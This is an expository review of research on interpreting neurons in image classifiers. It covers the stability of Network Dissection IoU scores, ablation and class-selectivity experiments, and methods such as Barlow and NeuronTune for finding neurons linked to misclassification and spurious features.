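If $N$ is 500, the 95% limit is 0.06. Because a search picks the best of many concepts, the limit has to hold for all 1,105 of them at once, which raises it to 0.10, about the mean IoU of the ten-concept formulas. These are worst-case limits, and the ordinary margin of error for an IoU of 0.10 with 500 images is about 0.03. Scores will be noisiest for rare concepts on neurons that are seldom active, because $N$ is small for them.

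Explanations vary much more when the probing images come from a different collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran Network Dissection on a ResNet-18 scene classifier, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. For 123 neurons, the best label had an IoU above 0.04 in both collections. Of these neurons, 60 had very different labels in the two collections according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix. Neuron 239, for instance, was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

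Polysemantic neurons could produce such pairs, but only 7 of the 69 neurons scored above 0.04 for both of their labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets are the cause. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible.

The scores change between datasets as much as the labels do. The appendix lists each neuron's IoU on ADE20k and Pascal, and the correlation between the two, calculated from these figures, is close to zero. Neuron 257 has one of the lowest scores on ADE20k (0.042, for "tent") and the highest on Pascal (0.279, for "bus"). Leaving out neurons with low scores probably weakens this correlation, and Pascal has a different set of objects to match. Even so, a high IoU seems to depend on the images as well as the neuron, so the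 correlation of 0.31 on ADE20k may not appear on Pascal.

ADE20k is probably the better choice for a scene classifier. Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained a scene classifier's last layer to imitate its original answers, once on ADE20k and once on Pascal. The retrained version matched those answers 75.7% of the time with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, which suggests that ADE20k is closer to the photographs the classifier learned from.

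Resampling would not reveal some errors in IoU. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) examines neuron 269 of a ResNet-18 scene classifier. Photographs of the ocean are among those that activate it most, yet "ocean" has an IoU of 0, while "nursery", "cradle" and "attic" score highly despite looking little alike. Repeating the analysis with a second score would guard against such cases. The paper uses AUC, the probability that an image with the concept activates the neuron more than an image without it. But AUC failed Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks. The correlation between concept labels and activations passed them, so it is a safer second score.

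### An order for the checks

Anyone repeating the measurement could follow these steps. Nobody appears to have carried out steps 2 to 6 for this correlation.

1. Measure the stability of the labels and scores, by resampling the probing images and by trying a second collection. Published studies have done this for labels, but not for the correlation with accuracy. If the ranking of neurons is unstable, stop here and find better probing images.
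2. Remove the scene names, search for new formulas and recompute the correlation.
3. Subtract the accuracy expected from each neuron's class mix.
4. Allow for the size and frequency of each formula.
5. Add the classifier's confidence, and report the result separately, since it answers a different question.
6. Resample the images and repeat steps 2 to 5 on each resample to get intervals. Only then correct for noise, and give the uncorrected figure next to the corrected one.

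## Testing what neurons contribute by removing or retraining them

The correlation of 0.31 comes from an intact network, so it cannot show that any neuron helps the classifier. A more direct test is ablation, which means removing a neuron and measuring accuracy again. Researchers usually set the neuron's output to zero for every image, without retraining the rest of the network.

The invented bedroom photograph with the bed, lamp and stove neurons illustrates the difference. The classifier wrongly answers "hotel room" while the bed and lamp neurons are both active, so the mistake lowers both neurons' accuracy when active. Setting the bed neuron to zero changes the scores to 0.2 for bedroom, 0.8 for hotel room and 0 for kitchen, and the answer is still wrong. Setting the lamp neuron to zero instead changes them to 2.0, 1.8 and −1.0, and the classifier correctly answers "bedroom".

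A neuron's contribution on the images that activate it is the classifier's accuracy on those images minus its accuracy on them after the neuron is removed. For the neuron that is active on 500 images, the classifier gets 340 of them right. If removing the neuron turns 25 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, the classifier then gets 325 right. The accuracy when active is 68% and the lift is 13 points, but the contribution is only 3 points. Correlating this contribution with IoU would test whether describable neurons help more than others. The published experiments are similar, but they measure either the damage from removal or the interpretability differently.

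A neuron can contribute a lot to a classifier's accuracy and still be unreliable. Removing a neuron that detects grass could lower accuracy by many points on ordinary photographs of cows. But on photographs of horses in fields, the same neuron raises the score for "cow", so removing it could improve accuracy. The effect of removal therefore depends on the test images, and a shortcut like grass will look valuable on ordinary ones.

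### Class selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, asked whether removing a neuron does more damage if the neuron responds mainly to one class. They adapted a measure from neuroscience. For each class, one averages the neuron's activation over all test images of that class. If $\mu_{max}$ is the highest of these averages and $\mu_{-max}$ is the mean for all the other classes, then

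$$\text{class selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}} .$$

Suppose a bed neuron's average activation is 1.2 for bedrooms, 0.9 for hotel rooms, 0.2 for kitchens and 0.1 for streets. The mean for the last three is 0.4, so the neuron's selectivity is (1.2 − 0.4)/(1.2 + 0.4), or 0.5. A neuron with the same average for every class scores 0, and one that is active for a single class scores 1.

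Class selectivity is not the same as interpretability. In a classifier with 365 classes, a neuron that detected sky perfectly, responding equally to 150 kinds of outdoor scene and to nothing else, would have a selectivity of only 0.42. A neuron that responded to a single class because of a texture nobody can name would have a selectivity of 1. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features such as objects, and that their results may not apply to that kind of selectivity.

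### Whether removing selective neurons does more damage

They tested three networks: a small one for MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They removed each neuron in turn, measured how much the loss on test images rose, and compared this increase with the neuron's selectivity using Spearman's rank correlation.

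On MNIST, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted the damage. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing selective neurons was no more harmful than removing others.

Depth probably explains part of the negative correlation. Selectivity rises from early to late layers, and removing early neurons does more damage, so pooling the layers would produce a negative correlation even if there were none within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation layer by layer, most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. The later layers are more relevant here because Mu and Andreas studied only the last convolutional layer of their scene classifier.

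The selectivity index gives low scores to neurons that carry some information about many classes, which might have hidden a relationship. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with mutual information, which counts that information, and got similar results.

In the same paper, individual neurons mattered most in the networks that were least reliable on new images, which is a good reason not to treat a neuron's importance as a sign of quality. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could fit only by memorising, lost accuracy faster as neurons were removed than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks all trained on true labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood removals better than the five that did worst.

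The damage also depends on how one removes a neuron. In the CIFAR-10 networks, fixing neurons at their average activation hurt accuracy more than fixing them at zero. Morcos and colleagues chose zero for all their experiments.

### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy does not show most of what a neuron does. In their main example, an AlexNet trained on Places365 has a neuron that responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

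These figures are compatible because each class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the drops in all 365 classes. The losses on youth hostels and bedrooms add up to 38 points, which contributes about 0.1 points (38/365) to the average, or roughly half of the overall drop.

Many neurons are like the bed neuron. Removing any single neuron from the last convolutional layer changed overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but for more than half of the neurons, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points.

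Some of these drops are partly luck, because the worst of 365 results will show a drop even if a neuron does nothing useful. Each class has 200 test images. If removing a neuron changed about six answers per class from right to wrong and about six from wrong to right at random, the worst class would still lose around 5 points. Drops of 15 or 23 points are far too large to come from such random changes. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of all the neurons in a layer. Removing a neuron usually did more damage to its worst-hit class than removing a random direction did.

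They then correlated the damage with several properties of the neurons, including IoU with the best single concept. In their analysis, a positive correlation means that neurons with higher values of a property tended to cause less damage, as if they had recorded a loss of 10 points as −10.

| Property of the neuron | Damage to overall accuracy | Damage to the worst-hit class |
|---|---|---|
| Higher concept IoU | Less (positive correlation) | More (negative correlation) |
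| Higher class selectivity | Less (positive correlation) | More (stronger negative correlation) |

Removing a well-explained neuron tended to do less harm overall but more harm to the class it affected most. Zhou and colleagues suggest that IoU is less strongly linked to worst-class damage than selectivity is because neurons that match a concept contribute to many classes.

Neither link seems strong. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports a correlation of about −0.22 between selectivity and worst-class damage and describes it as relatively weak. Some selective neurons were critical to a class, but many were unimportant. A correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variance in the rankings, and the figure for IoU should be even lower.

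A neuron's concept helps predict which class is harmed most by removing the neuron. Zhou and colleagues fitted a simple model to three AlexNets and tested it on two others. The model used a neuron's IoU with each concept to predict the most harmed class out of 365, and was right for 38.7% of neurons. Models that used class selectivity instead were right for 38.1%, a difference of three neurons out of 512. The task is easier if the concepts include scene names, as Broden's do, but random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

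### Why both papers can be right

Morcos and colleagues measured the total damage from removing a neuron, and Zhou and colleagues also measured how concentrated that damage is in particular classes. If removing a specialised neuron lowers accuracy by 20 points in one class, 15 in another and not at all elsewhere, overall accuracy falls by only about 0.1 points. If removing a more general neuron lowers accuracy by half a point in every class, overall accuracy falls by 0.5 points, although the drop is barely noticeable in any single class. Specialised neurons can therefore seem less important than general ones when judged by total damage, but more important when judged by how concentrated the damage is.

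Removing a specialised neuron can also improve accuracy on other classes. If a bed neuron sometimes makes the classifier label a hospital ward "bedroom", removing it improves accuracy on wards, which offsets part of the loss on bedrooms. Zhou and colleagues found small gains in other classes, but those classes had no obvious connection to what the neuron responds to.

The total loss of accuracy across all classes matters when shrinking a network, while the loss on a single class matters when auditing how a classifier recognises that class, such as bedrooms. Neither measure shows that the neuron is reliable. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a neuron that responds to trade signs on a white background reduced accuracy most on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. The classifier evidently uses this neuron to recognise ambulances, but the neuron may also be active on a bakery's white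 delivery van.

### Removing several neurons at once

Bau and colleagues removed groups of neurons from the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier. For each class, they ranked the layer's 512 neurons by how much damage each caused when removed alone. They then tested the classifier's ability to tell that class from all the others, on a balanced test where guessing is right 50% of the time. They ranked the neurons on training images and measured the damage on separate images, so lucky choices would not inflate the results.

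| Neurons removed | Accuracy at recognising ski resorts | Accuracy at naming all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important neurons for recognizing ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Feucht and Bau note that removing the snow neuron alone lowered ski resort accuracy by 9–10%. Other classes also depend on a few neurons. On average, removing a class's 20 most important neurons reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%.

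Bau and colleagues also counted the classes for which each neuron was among the four most important. Neurons with higher counts had higher IoU. This is probably the best evidence from removal experiments that describable neurons contribute more to classification. However, the count is based on rank, so it does not measure how much accuracy a neuron adds. The result could also arise from how common the concepts are. Trees appear in many kinds of scene, so a tree neuron can matter to many classes, and common concepts can also reach a higher IoU, up to a point. Comparing neurons whose concepts are equally common would help to test whether this explains the result.

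Removing neurons in groups partly solves a problem with removing them one at a time. Ten neurons in Mu and Andreas's classifier have the label "bed". If several of them do the same job, removing any one may change almost nothing, even though the classifier needs at least some of them. According to *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed that selectivity did not predict importance when they removed neurons one at a time, but selectivity appeared to be beneficial when they removed many together.

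In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) propose a test that addresses interpretability more directly. If neurons that detect curves are necessary, removing them should lower accuracy on round objects, and the loss should be larger for neurons that are more selective for curves. They would compare this with removing a weighted combination of neurons that represents curves. If that lowered accuracy more, the network would depend more on patterns across neurons than on individual curve detectors.

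### Training a network to be more or less selective

Whichever neurons are removed, the damage shows only how much this particular network depends on them, because the rest of the network learned its weights with those neurons present. A network trained without such neurons might have done just as well.

To get around this, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training instead, by adding a second term to the loss:

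$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \, \mu_{SI} .$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the class selectivity of the network's neurons, averaged within each layer and then across layers so that large layers do not dominate. If $\alpha$ is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces selectivity, and if $\alpha$ is positive, training increases it. They left out the output layer, where neurons must be selective because each one represents a class. They trained 20 networks for each setting, and these are the results of reducing selectivity.

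| Network and images | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Up from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No detectable change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | No detectable change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | Down about 2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 5 | Down 0.5 points |
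| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 10 | Down about 1 point |

Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In the ResNet-18, even the weakest reward for selectivity caused a significant decline, and the strongest reduced accuracy to about 25%. Penalties of the same strength did not cause similar harm. At a strength of 2.0, networks penalized for selectivity were about 6% more accurate than those rewarded for it. Interference with learning to classify, which any extra training term can cause, therefore does not explain the difference.

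The penalty could cause a network to spread each selective response over several neurons, so that no single neuron looked selective. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved from single neurons to groups of them. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest selectivity hardly changed with the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the penalty has less effect in these layers because they are so close to the output.

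The penalty experiments are therefore strong evidence that neurons earlier in the network can be much less selective with little loss of accuracy, but weaker evidence about the last convolutional layer, where Mu and Andreas found their correlation.

Meta AI's plain-language account of this research (2020) describes class-selective neurons as "easily interpretable" and concludes that such neurons can impair a network. That goes further than the experiments, which measured class selectivity and did not test whether people could still describe the neurons. The penalty would lower the selectivity score of a neuron that responds only to corridors, but it would affect the sky neuron much less because that neuron's selectivity is already low.

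The same account mentions follow-up experiments in which networks with lower selectivity were more robust to blur and noise, but more vulnerable to images deliberately manipulated to fool them. The effect of lower selectivity on a classifier's reliability therefore depends on how the images are altered.

### When selective neurons matter during training

It is puzzling that networks learn selective neurons if they can do without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for an answer by following ResNet-50 networks through their training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell over the next few epochs and stayed lower in the early and middle parts of the network, but remained high in the last part.

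Researchers applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the networks' early and middle layers, starting at different times. A strong penalty applied throughout training left the networks significantly less accurate. If the researchers switched it off after the first few epochs, the networks slowly recovered over 20 or more epochs. Starting the penalty after one epoch or later did little harm. So the networks seem to need selective neurons in these layers only at the start of training, and those that remain afterwards seem to be mostly left over from that period.

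Ranadive and colleagues speculate that the selective neurons begin as crude shortcuts. In the first epochs, early and late layers represent images in similar ways, so late layers can reuse whatever class information early layers provide. The researchers do not know why selective neurons help at this stage. Rewarding selectivity during the first few epochs did not improve accuracy further.

The last part of the network also behaved differently in the removal experiments. In fully trained networks, removing the most selective neurons first did more damage there than removing neurons in random order, but less damage elsewhere. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship between selectivity and damage in late layers when they removed neurons one at a time. Removing many neurons together may explain the difference, since it also removes neurons that could compensate for the loss of another.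 Selective neurons may well matter as a group in the part of the network that Mu and Andreas studied.

### Rewarding interpretable neurons

Mu and Andreas introduced their correlation by asking whether it is desirable for a network to have more interpretable neurons. To answer this, one has to train networks that differ in interpretability and compare their accuracy. Comparing neurons within one network is not enough, because even if the classifier is more accurate when its interpretable neurons are active, training it to have more of them could use up capacity that it needs for other features.

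Some evidence comes from training methods that people use for other reasons. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the network had far fewer interpretable neurons and 2% lower accuracy. However, dropout changes much more than interpretability, and its effect on interpretability varies between networks. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that 40% dropout had little effect on interpretability in two ResNets but raised the clarity of neurons in VGG networks. The clarity score comes from the 50 images that most activate each neuron, so it does not measure the same thing as IoU.

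Attempts to change interpretability through the loss have had mixed results so far. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) tested a loss term that places neurons with related functions close together. The groups became better at producing a prediction by themselves, but individual neurons did not become more monosemantic, and accuracy fell by 1.6 points. The monosemanticity test used the spread of each neuron's responses over classes, so it would have missed neurons that came to match an object found in many classes.

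*Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) replaces the usual classification loss. On MNIST, the new loss produced weights that look like the digits they detect, with an accuracy of 92.49% compared with 92.50% for the usual loss. More readable weights therefore need not reduce accuracy. But the network had only one layer, whose ten neurons were the outputs for the ten digits, so the experiment doesn't show how the new loss would affect hidden neurons in a scene classifier.

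*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) proposes a score for how clearly a neuron's top images fall into separate, nameable groups. The paper suggests adding the score to the loss to study whether interpretability reduces performance, but only as a possible use.

Researchers still disagree about whether to increase or reduce monosemanticity. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of research on how networks work internally, calls the question unsettled, citing one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity rose with a model's capacity. The review also describes experiments on very small networks in which adding neurons to each layer reduced polysemanticity but required more computation. If this also holds for larger networks, comparisons have to use networks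 of the same size, since a bigger network may be both more accurate and more interpretable simply because of its size.

None of these experiments rewards neurons for matching human-labelled concepts and then measures a scene classifier's accuracy. One obstacle is that IoU treats a neuron as either active or inactive, so a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged and gives the training program nothing to follow. Leavitt and Morcos could put class selectivity into the loss because it varies smoothly. A smooth version of IoU is easy to write down. If $s$ is the neuron's activation at a position, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $c$ is 1 where the concept is present and 0 elsewhere, then

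$$\text{soft IoU} = \frac{\sum \min(s, c)}{\sum \max(s, c)} ,$$

where the sums run over all positions in all images. This equals the ordinary IoU when every activation is 0 or 1.

A fair test would compare several networks trained with this reward, several trained without it, and several trained with it but with each image's concept labels swapped for those of another image, all of the same size. The last group would show how much the reward affects accuracy regardless of what the concepts mean. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with concepts that only accompany a scene, such as watermarks, since rewarding neurons for detecting those could lower accuracy on unusual photographs.

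## Finding neurons that are active when the classifier is wrong

A correlation of 0.31 is weak enough that many neurons could be easy to describe but still tend to be active when the classifier is wrong. IoU cannot identify these neurons, so researchers instead check which features are unusually strong or weak on images the classifier gets wrong.

### Sorting mistakes into readable groups

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) presents Barlow, a method that examines one class at a time. It searches for a simple condition, such as "no buckle visible", under which the classifier often fails.

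The features are neurons in the last hidden layer of a second network, which was trained adversarially, meaning that it learned from images altered slightly, within a fixed limit, to raise its loss as much as possible. People usually find the neurons of such networks easier to understand. For each neuron, Barlow shows the images that activate it most, heatmaps of where it responds, and versions of the images altered to activate it even more. Because the neurons belong to a different network, they describe the photographs and not the inner workings of the classifier under test.

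Barlow judges a group of images $C$ within a larger set $S$ by two numbers. If $e(C)$ is the number of images in $C$ that the classifier gets wrong, then

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{e(C)}{|C|}, \qquad \text{error coverage} = \frac{e(C)}{e(S)} .$$

A useful group of images has a high error rate and includes a large share of the classifier's mistakes. A group of four images that the classifier always gets wrong has an error rate of 100%, but it may include only a tiny share of the mistakes.

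For each class, Barlow keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the classifier is wrong. It then fits a decision tree, which splits the images by whether a feature is above or below a threshold. The trees have at most three levels, because people struggle to keep longer rules in mind.

### The purse example

Singla and colleagues applied Barlow to an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The network misclassified 30.85% of the purse images. The best single split used a feature that responds to buckles. Purse images with low activation on this feature had an error rate of 41.79% and accounted for 64.09% of all the errors on purses.

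These figures also determine the error rate when the buckle feature is high. The low-buckle group's share of all purse images is

$$s = \frac{0.6409 \times 0.3085}{0.4179} \approx 0.473 ,$$

so the error rate in the other group is

$$\frac{(1 - 0.6409) \times 0.3085}{1 - 0.473} \approx 0.210 .$$

The purse class has about 1,300 images. The network misclassifies roughly 257 of the 615 images where the feature is low and roughly 144 of the 685 where it is high.

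The classifier's accuracy on purses is 79% when the buckle feature is active and 58% when it is not. This is probably because the classifier depends too much on buckles and makes too little use of the rest of the purse, so high accuracy when the feature is active may not mean the feature is reliable. Singla and colleagues call the feature overemphasised rather than spurious because a buckle can be a real part of a purse.

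Barlow finds correlations, so it cannot rule out that purses without visible buckles are simply harder to recognise. Covering the buckles in photographs that show them would help separate the two explanations. The 79% also applies only to purses. A neuron's usual accuracy when active includes every class that activates it, which for a buckle neuron might include belts and sandals.

The same calculation works for other classes. In this table, the error rates for the better group in each row are calculated from the published figures.

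| Class | Feature | Error, all images | Error, feature low | Error, feature high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purse | Buckle | 30.9% | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Baseball | Stitching | 10.7% | 30.3% | 0.5% |
| Monastery | Greenery | 38.6% | 63.5% | 31.8% |
| Maillot (a swimsuit) | Water | 65.9% | 58.9% | 75.6% |

All four features have short descriptions, but they differ greatly in how well they indicate whether the classifier is right. The classifier almost never fails on a baseball when the stitching, which is part of the ball, is visible. It errs twice as often on monasteries when there is no greenery, even though greenery is not part of a monastery. For swimsuits, it does worse when the water feature is active. Swimsuits are difficult partly because ImageNet has two classes called "maillot", as Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues point out in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022).

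One can also group images by the classifier's answer instead of the true label, which is closer to what a user sees. When the ResNet-50 answered "Rhodesian ridgeback" (a dog breed), it was wrong 31.8% of the time if the dog-collar feature was low and about 16% of the time if it was high.

For 59.6% of the 1,000 classes, a single split isolated a group of images that had an error rate at least 10 points above the class's own and contained at least 20% of the class's errors. Grouping images by the classifier's answer gave such a split for only 21.1% of classes. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because Singla and colleagues scored each split on the same images they had used to find it. They used the classifier's training images because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 per class, and error rates on new images may differ.

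### Whether people understood the features

A feature helps an engineer only if the engineer can tell what it responds to. Singla and colleagues therefore showed 1,200 feature visualisations to 312 crowd workers. About five workers saw each one. More than 800 visualisations had average ratings above 3 for both ease and confidence. Workers found the heatmaps the most useful part.

Workers can rate a feature as easy to describe without describing it correctly. They rated one feature from the analysis of scuba divers as easy, but their descriptions of it included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "monkey-like". The study measured how similar the descriptions were to each other, but did not test whether they predicted the feature's activation on new images.

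In a second study, 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft each inspected the classifier's mistakes on two classes. All could describe the features for at least one class, and ten could for both. The others had trouble with features that combined several things, such as sky and wires. Participants also recognised features the classifier should not need. One noticed that a feature for seat belts seemed to detect hair. To reduce the errors, participants most often proposed collecting more varied photographs.

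*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) later measured how common such features are, using the five neurons that contribute most to each ImageNet class in an adversarially trained network. Crowd workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs (about one in eight) to be spurious. For 15 classes, they judged all five neurons spurious.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes a way to automate part of this sorting. A researcher lists the concepts a class should depend on, such as a siren and emergency lights for an ambulance. The program then measures how closely each important neuron matches the expected concepts and spurious ones.

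### Flagging neurons without explaining them

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, found harmful neurons without describing them at all. For neuron $i$ and class $y$, they compute

$$\delta_i^y = \text{median activation when wrong} - \text{median activation when right} ,$$

where both medians cover only images of class $y$. A positive score means that the neuron is typically more active on the images of that class that the classifier gets wrong.

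Suppose a classifier distinguishes landbirds from waterbirds. On correctly classified landbirds, a water neuron has activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, with a median of 0.2. On misclassified landbirds, its activations are 0.8, 1.1 and 1.3, with a median of 1.1. The score is the difference between the medians, 0.9, and the method flags the neuron. A neuron for short beaks with a median of 0.9 on misclassified landbirds and 1.4 on correctly classified ones would score −0.5 and remain in use.

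The method works because a classifier that depends on the background tends to misclassify images with unusual backgrounds. If most landbirds in the training images are on land, the classifier will be right about those and wrong about many landbirds on water. Comparing the medians then amounts to comparing landbirds on water with landbirds on land. Zheng and colleagues prove this for a simplified linear model in which the feature that usually accompanies the class is present in more than three quarters of the images.

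The method then sets the flagged neurons to zero and retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from each class.

The main test was Waterbirds, a collection made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images. Only 184 images show landbirds on water, and only 56 show waterbirds on land. A classifier can fail on most of these rare images and still have high average accuracy, so researchers report worst-group accuracy. They divide the test images into groups by class and companion, which here gives four groups, and take the lowest accuracy of any group:

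$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \, \text{accuracy}(g) .$$

The other image test with labelled groups was CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The classifier predicts whether the person's hair is blond, and gender is the spurious feature because few of the blond people are men.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
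| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 97.3% | 47.2% | 95.6% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 82.7% | – | 53.9% | – |
| NeuronTune | 92.2% | 94.4% | 83.1% | 92.0% |
| NeuronTune, also retrained on validation images | 92.5% | 94.5% | 87.3% | 90.3% |

(In the last row, half of the validation images served to flag neurons and the other half to retrain the last layer.)

Silencing the flagged neurons accounts for about half of the improvement on Waterbirds and most of it on CelebA. The rest comes from retraining with balanced classes. However, average accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points.

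The flagged activations have to be silenced completely, because the retrained last layer can offset weaker activations with larger weights. On CelebA, reducing them to 20% of their value gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, no better than leaving them unchanged. The choice of images used to flag the neurons also matters. With training images, worst-group accuracy reached only 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA, probably because the network had memorised many of those images and so made too few informative mistakes.

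The sizes of these improvements are hard to compare between papers because the starting accuracies differ so much. Before any correction, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.6% here, 57.3% in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) and 45.9% in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026). The final accuracies are a better guide. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) reports that CPT, a method that uses group labels, reached 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.0% on CelebA. Without group labels, NeuronTune comes close to this on Waterbirds but not on CelebA.

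### What the flagged neurons respond to

Zheng and colleagues then looked at the neurons with the highest scores. The neurons for landbirds responded mainly to water backgrounds, and those for waterbirds mainly to land. For people who are not blond, the images that most activated the neurons all showed women.

For landbirds, the neurons with the lowest scores responded to both birds and land backgrounds. Landbirds usually appear on land, so a land neuron is active on landbirds that the classifier gets right, just as the buckle feature is active on correctly classified purses. A test limited to landbirds would therefore not flag it. NeuronTune catches it when it tests the other class, because it silences any neuron flagged for at least one class.

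This rule may work poorly when there are many classes. Zheng and colleagues argue that in a well-defined task, a neuron biased for one class cannot be a core contributor to another. But *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) found that 63.8% of the spurious features it identified in ImageNet were core features of some other class. Flowers, for example, are spurious for monarch butterflies but core for daisies.

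A scene classifier could easily have this problem. Bedrooms that it mistakes for hotel rooms probably activate its hotel-room neurons more than other bedrooms do. NeuronTune would then silence those neurons, although the classifier needs them to recognise hotel rooms. NeuronTune's published tests use at most nine classes, whereas Places365 has 365. NeuronTune might avoid the problem by silencing each neuron only for the classes where it was flagged.

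Because the score can be computed without an explanation of the neuron, it could also provide a new test of whether interpretable neurons are more reliable. If they are, neurons with higher IoU should tend to have lower scores. Zheng and colleagues did not measure IoU, and their examples do not answer the question, because "water background" is as easy to describe as "beak".

### Neurons that matter for the rare images

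You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for neurons that the classifier needs to classify training images from the rare groups correctly, whereas NeuronTune is used to find neurons whose removal helps on those groups. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. For each of the four groups, they chose up to three neurons from the whole network whose weights had the largest gradient, meaning that small changes to those weights would most affect the loss on that group. They then set the neurons to zero.

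| Group | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

(Both columns give the accuracy before any removal.)

Removing these neurons changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 points in the rare groups, but by no more than 2.15 points in the common ones. The largest change was for landbirds on water, where it amounted to 22 of 184 images. Removing the neurons with the largest weights gave similar results.

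You et al. call these neurons "critical" and conclude that the network uses them to memorise unusual training images. The best evidence is that altering the neurons lowered training accuracy but left test accuracy on the rare groups fairly stable. Altering a neuron that detected something useful about landbirds should affect accuracy on new photographs too.

The contrast between rare and common groups is weaker evidence. The classifier gets about 97% of the common images right, probably most of them by a wide margin, so a small disturbance changes few answers. It gets only half of the rare images right, so more of them are likely to be close to the boundary between the classes, and removing any influential neuron could change many answers.

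They also fine-tuned networks to give similar outputs with and without the critical neurons. This raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy by 16.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.8 points on CelebA. But fine-tuning changes the whole network, so the improvement does not show that these few neurons caused the low worst-group accuracy.

The choice of neurons did not depend on whether anyone could describe them, so the study does not link memorisation to interpretability. But it does strengthen the case for using images outside the training set to measure accuracy when active.

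### Predicting a mistake from an explanation

A readable explanation can also help someone predict a classifier's mistake. Mu and Andreas read the explanations of the neurons with the largest last-layer weights for a class. Many made sense. For example, the neurons that contributed most to "swimming hole" responded to water, foliage and rivers. When an explanation suggested a spurious feature or an unrelated concept, they edited a photograph to match the explanation, or to no longer match it, and checked whether the classifier's answer changed as expected.

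One of the neurons that contributed to "swimming hole" responded to water that is not blue. This suggests that the classifier should be less likely to answer "swimming hole" if the water is blue. When Mu and Andreas turned the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, the answer changed to "grotto".

Another neuron contributed to the class "clean room", a dust-free laboratory, but also responded to ice and igloos. Adding an igloo to a photograph of a corridor changed the classifier's answer from "corridor" to "clean room".

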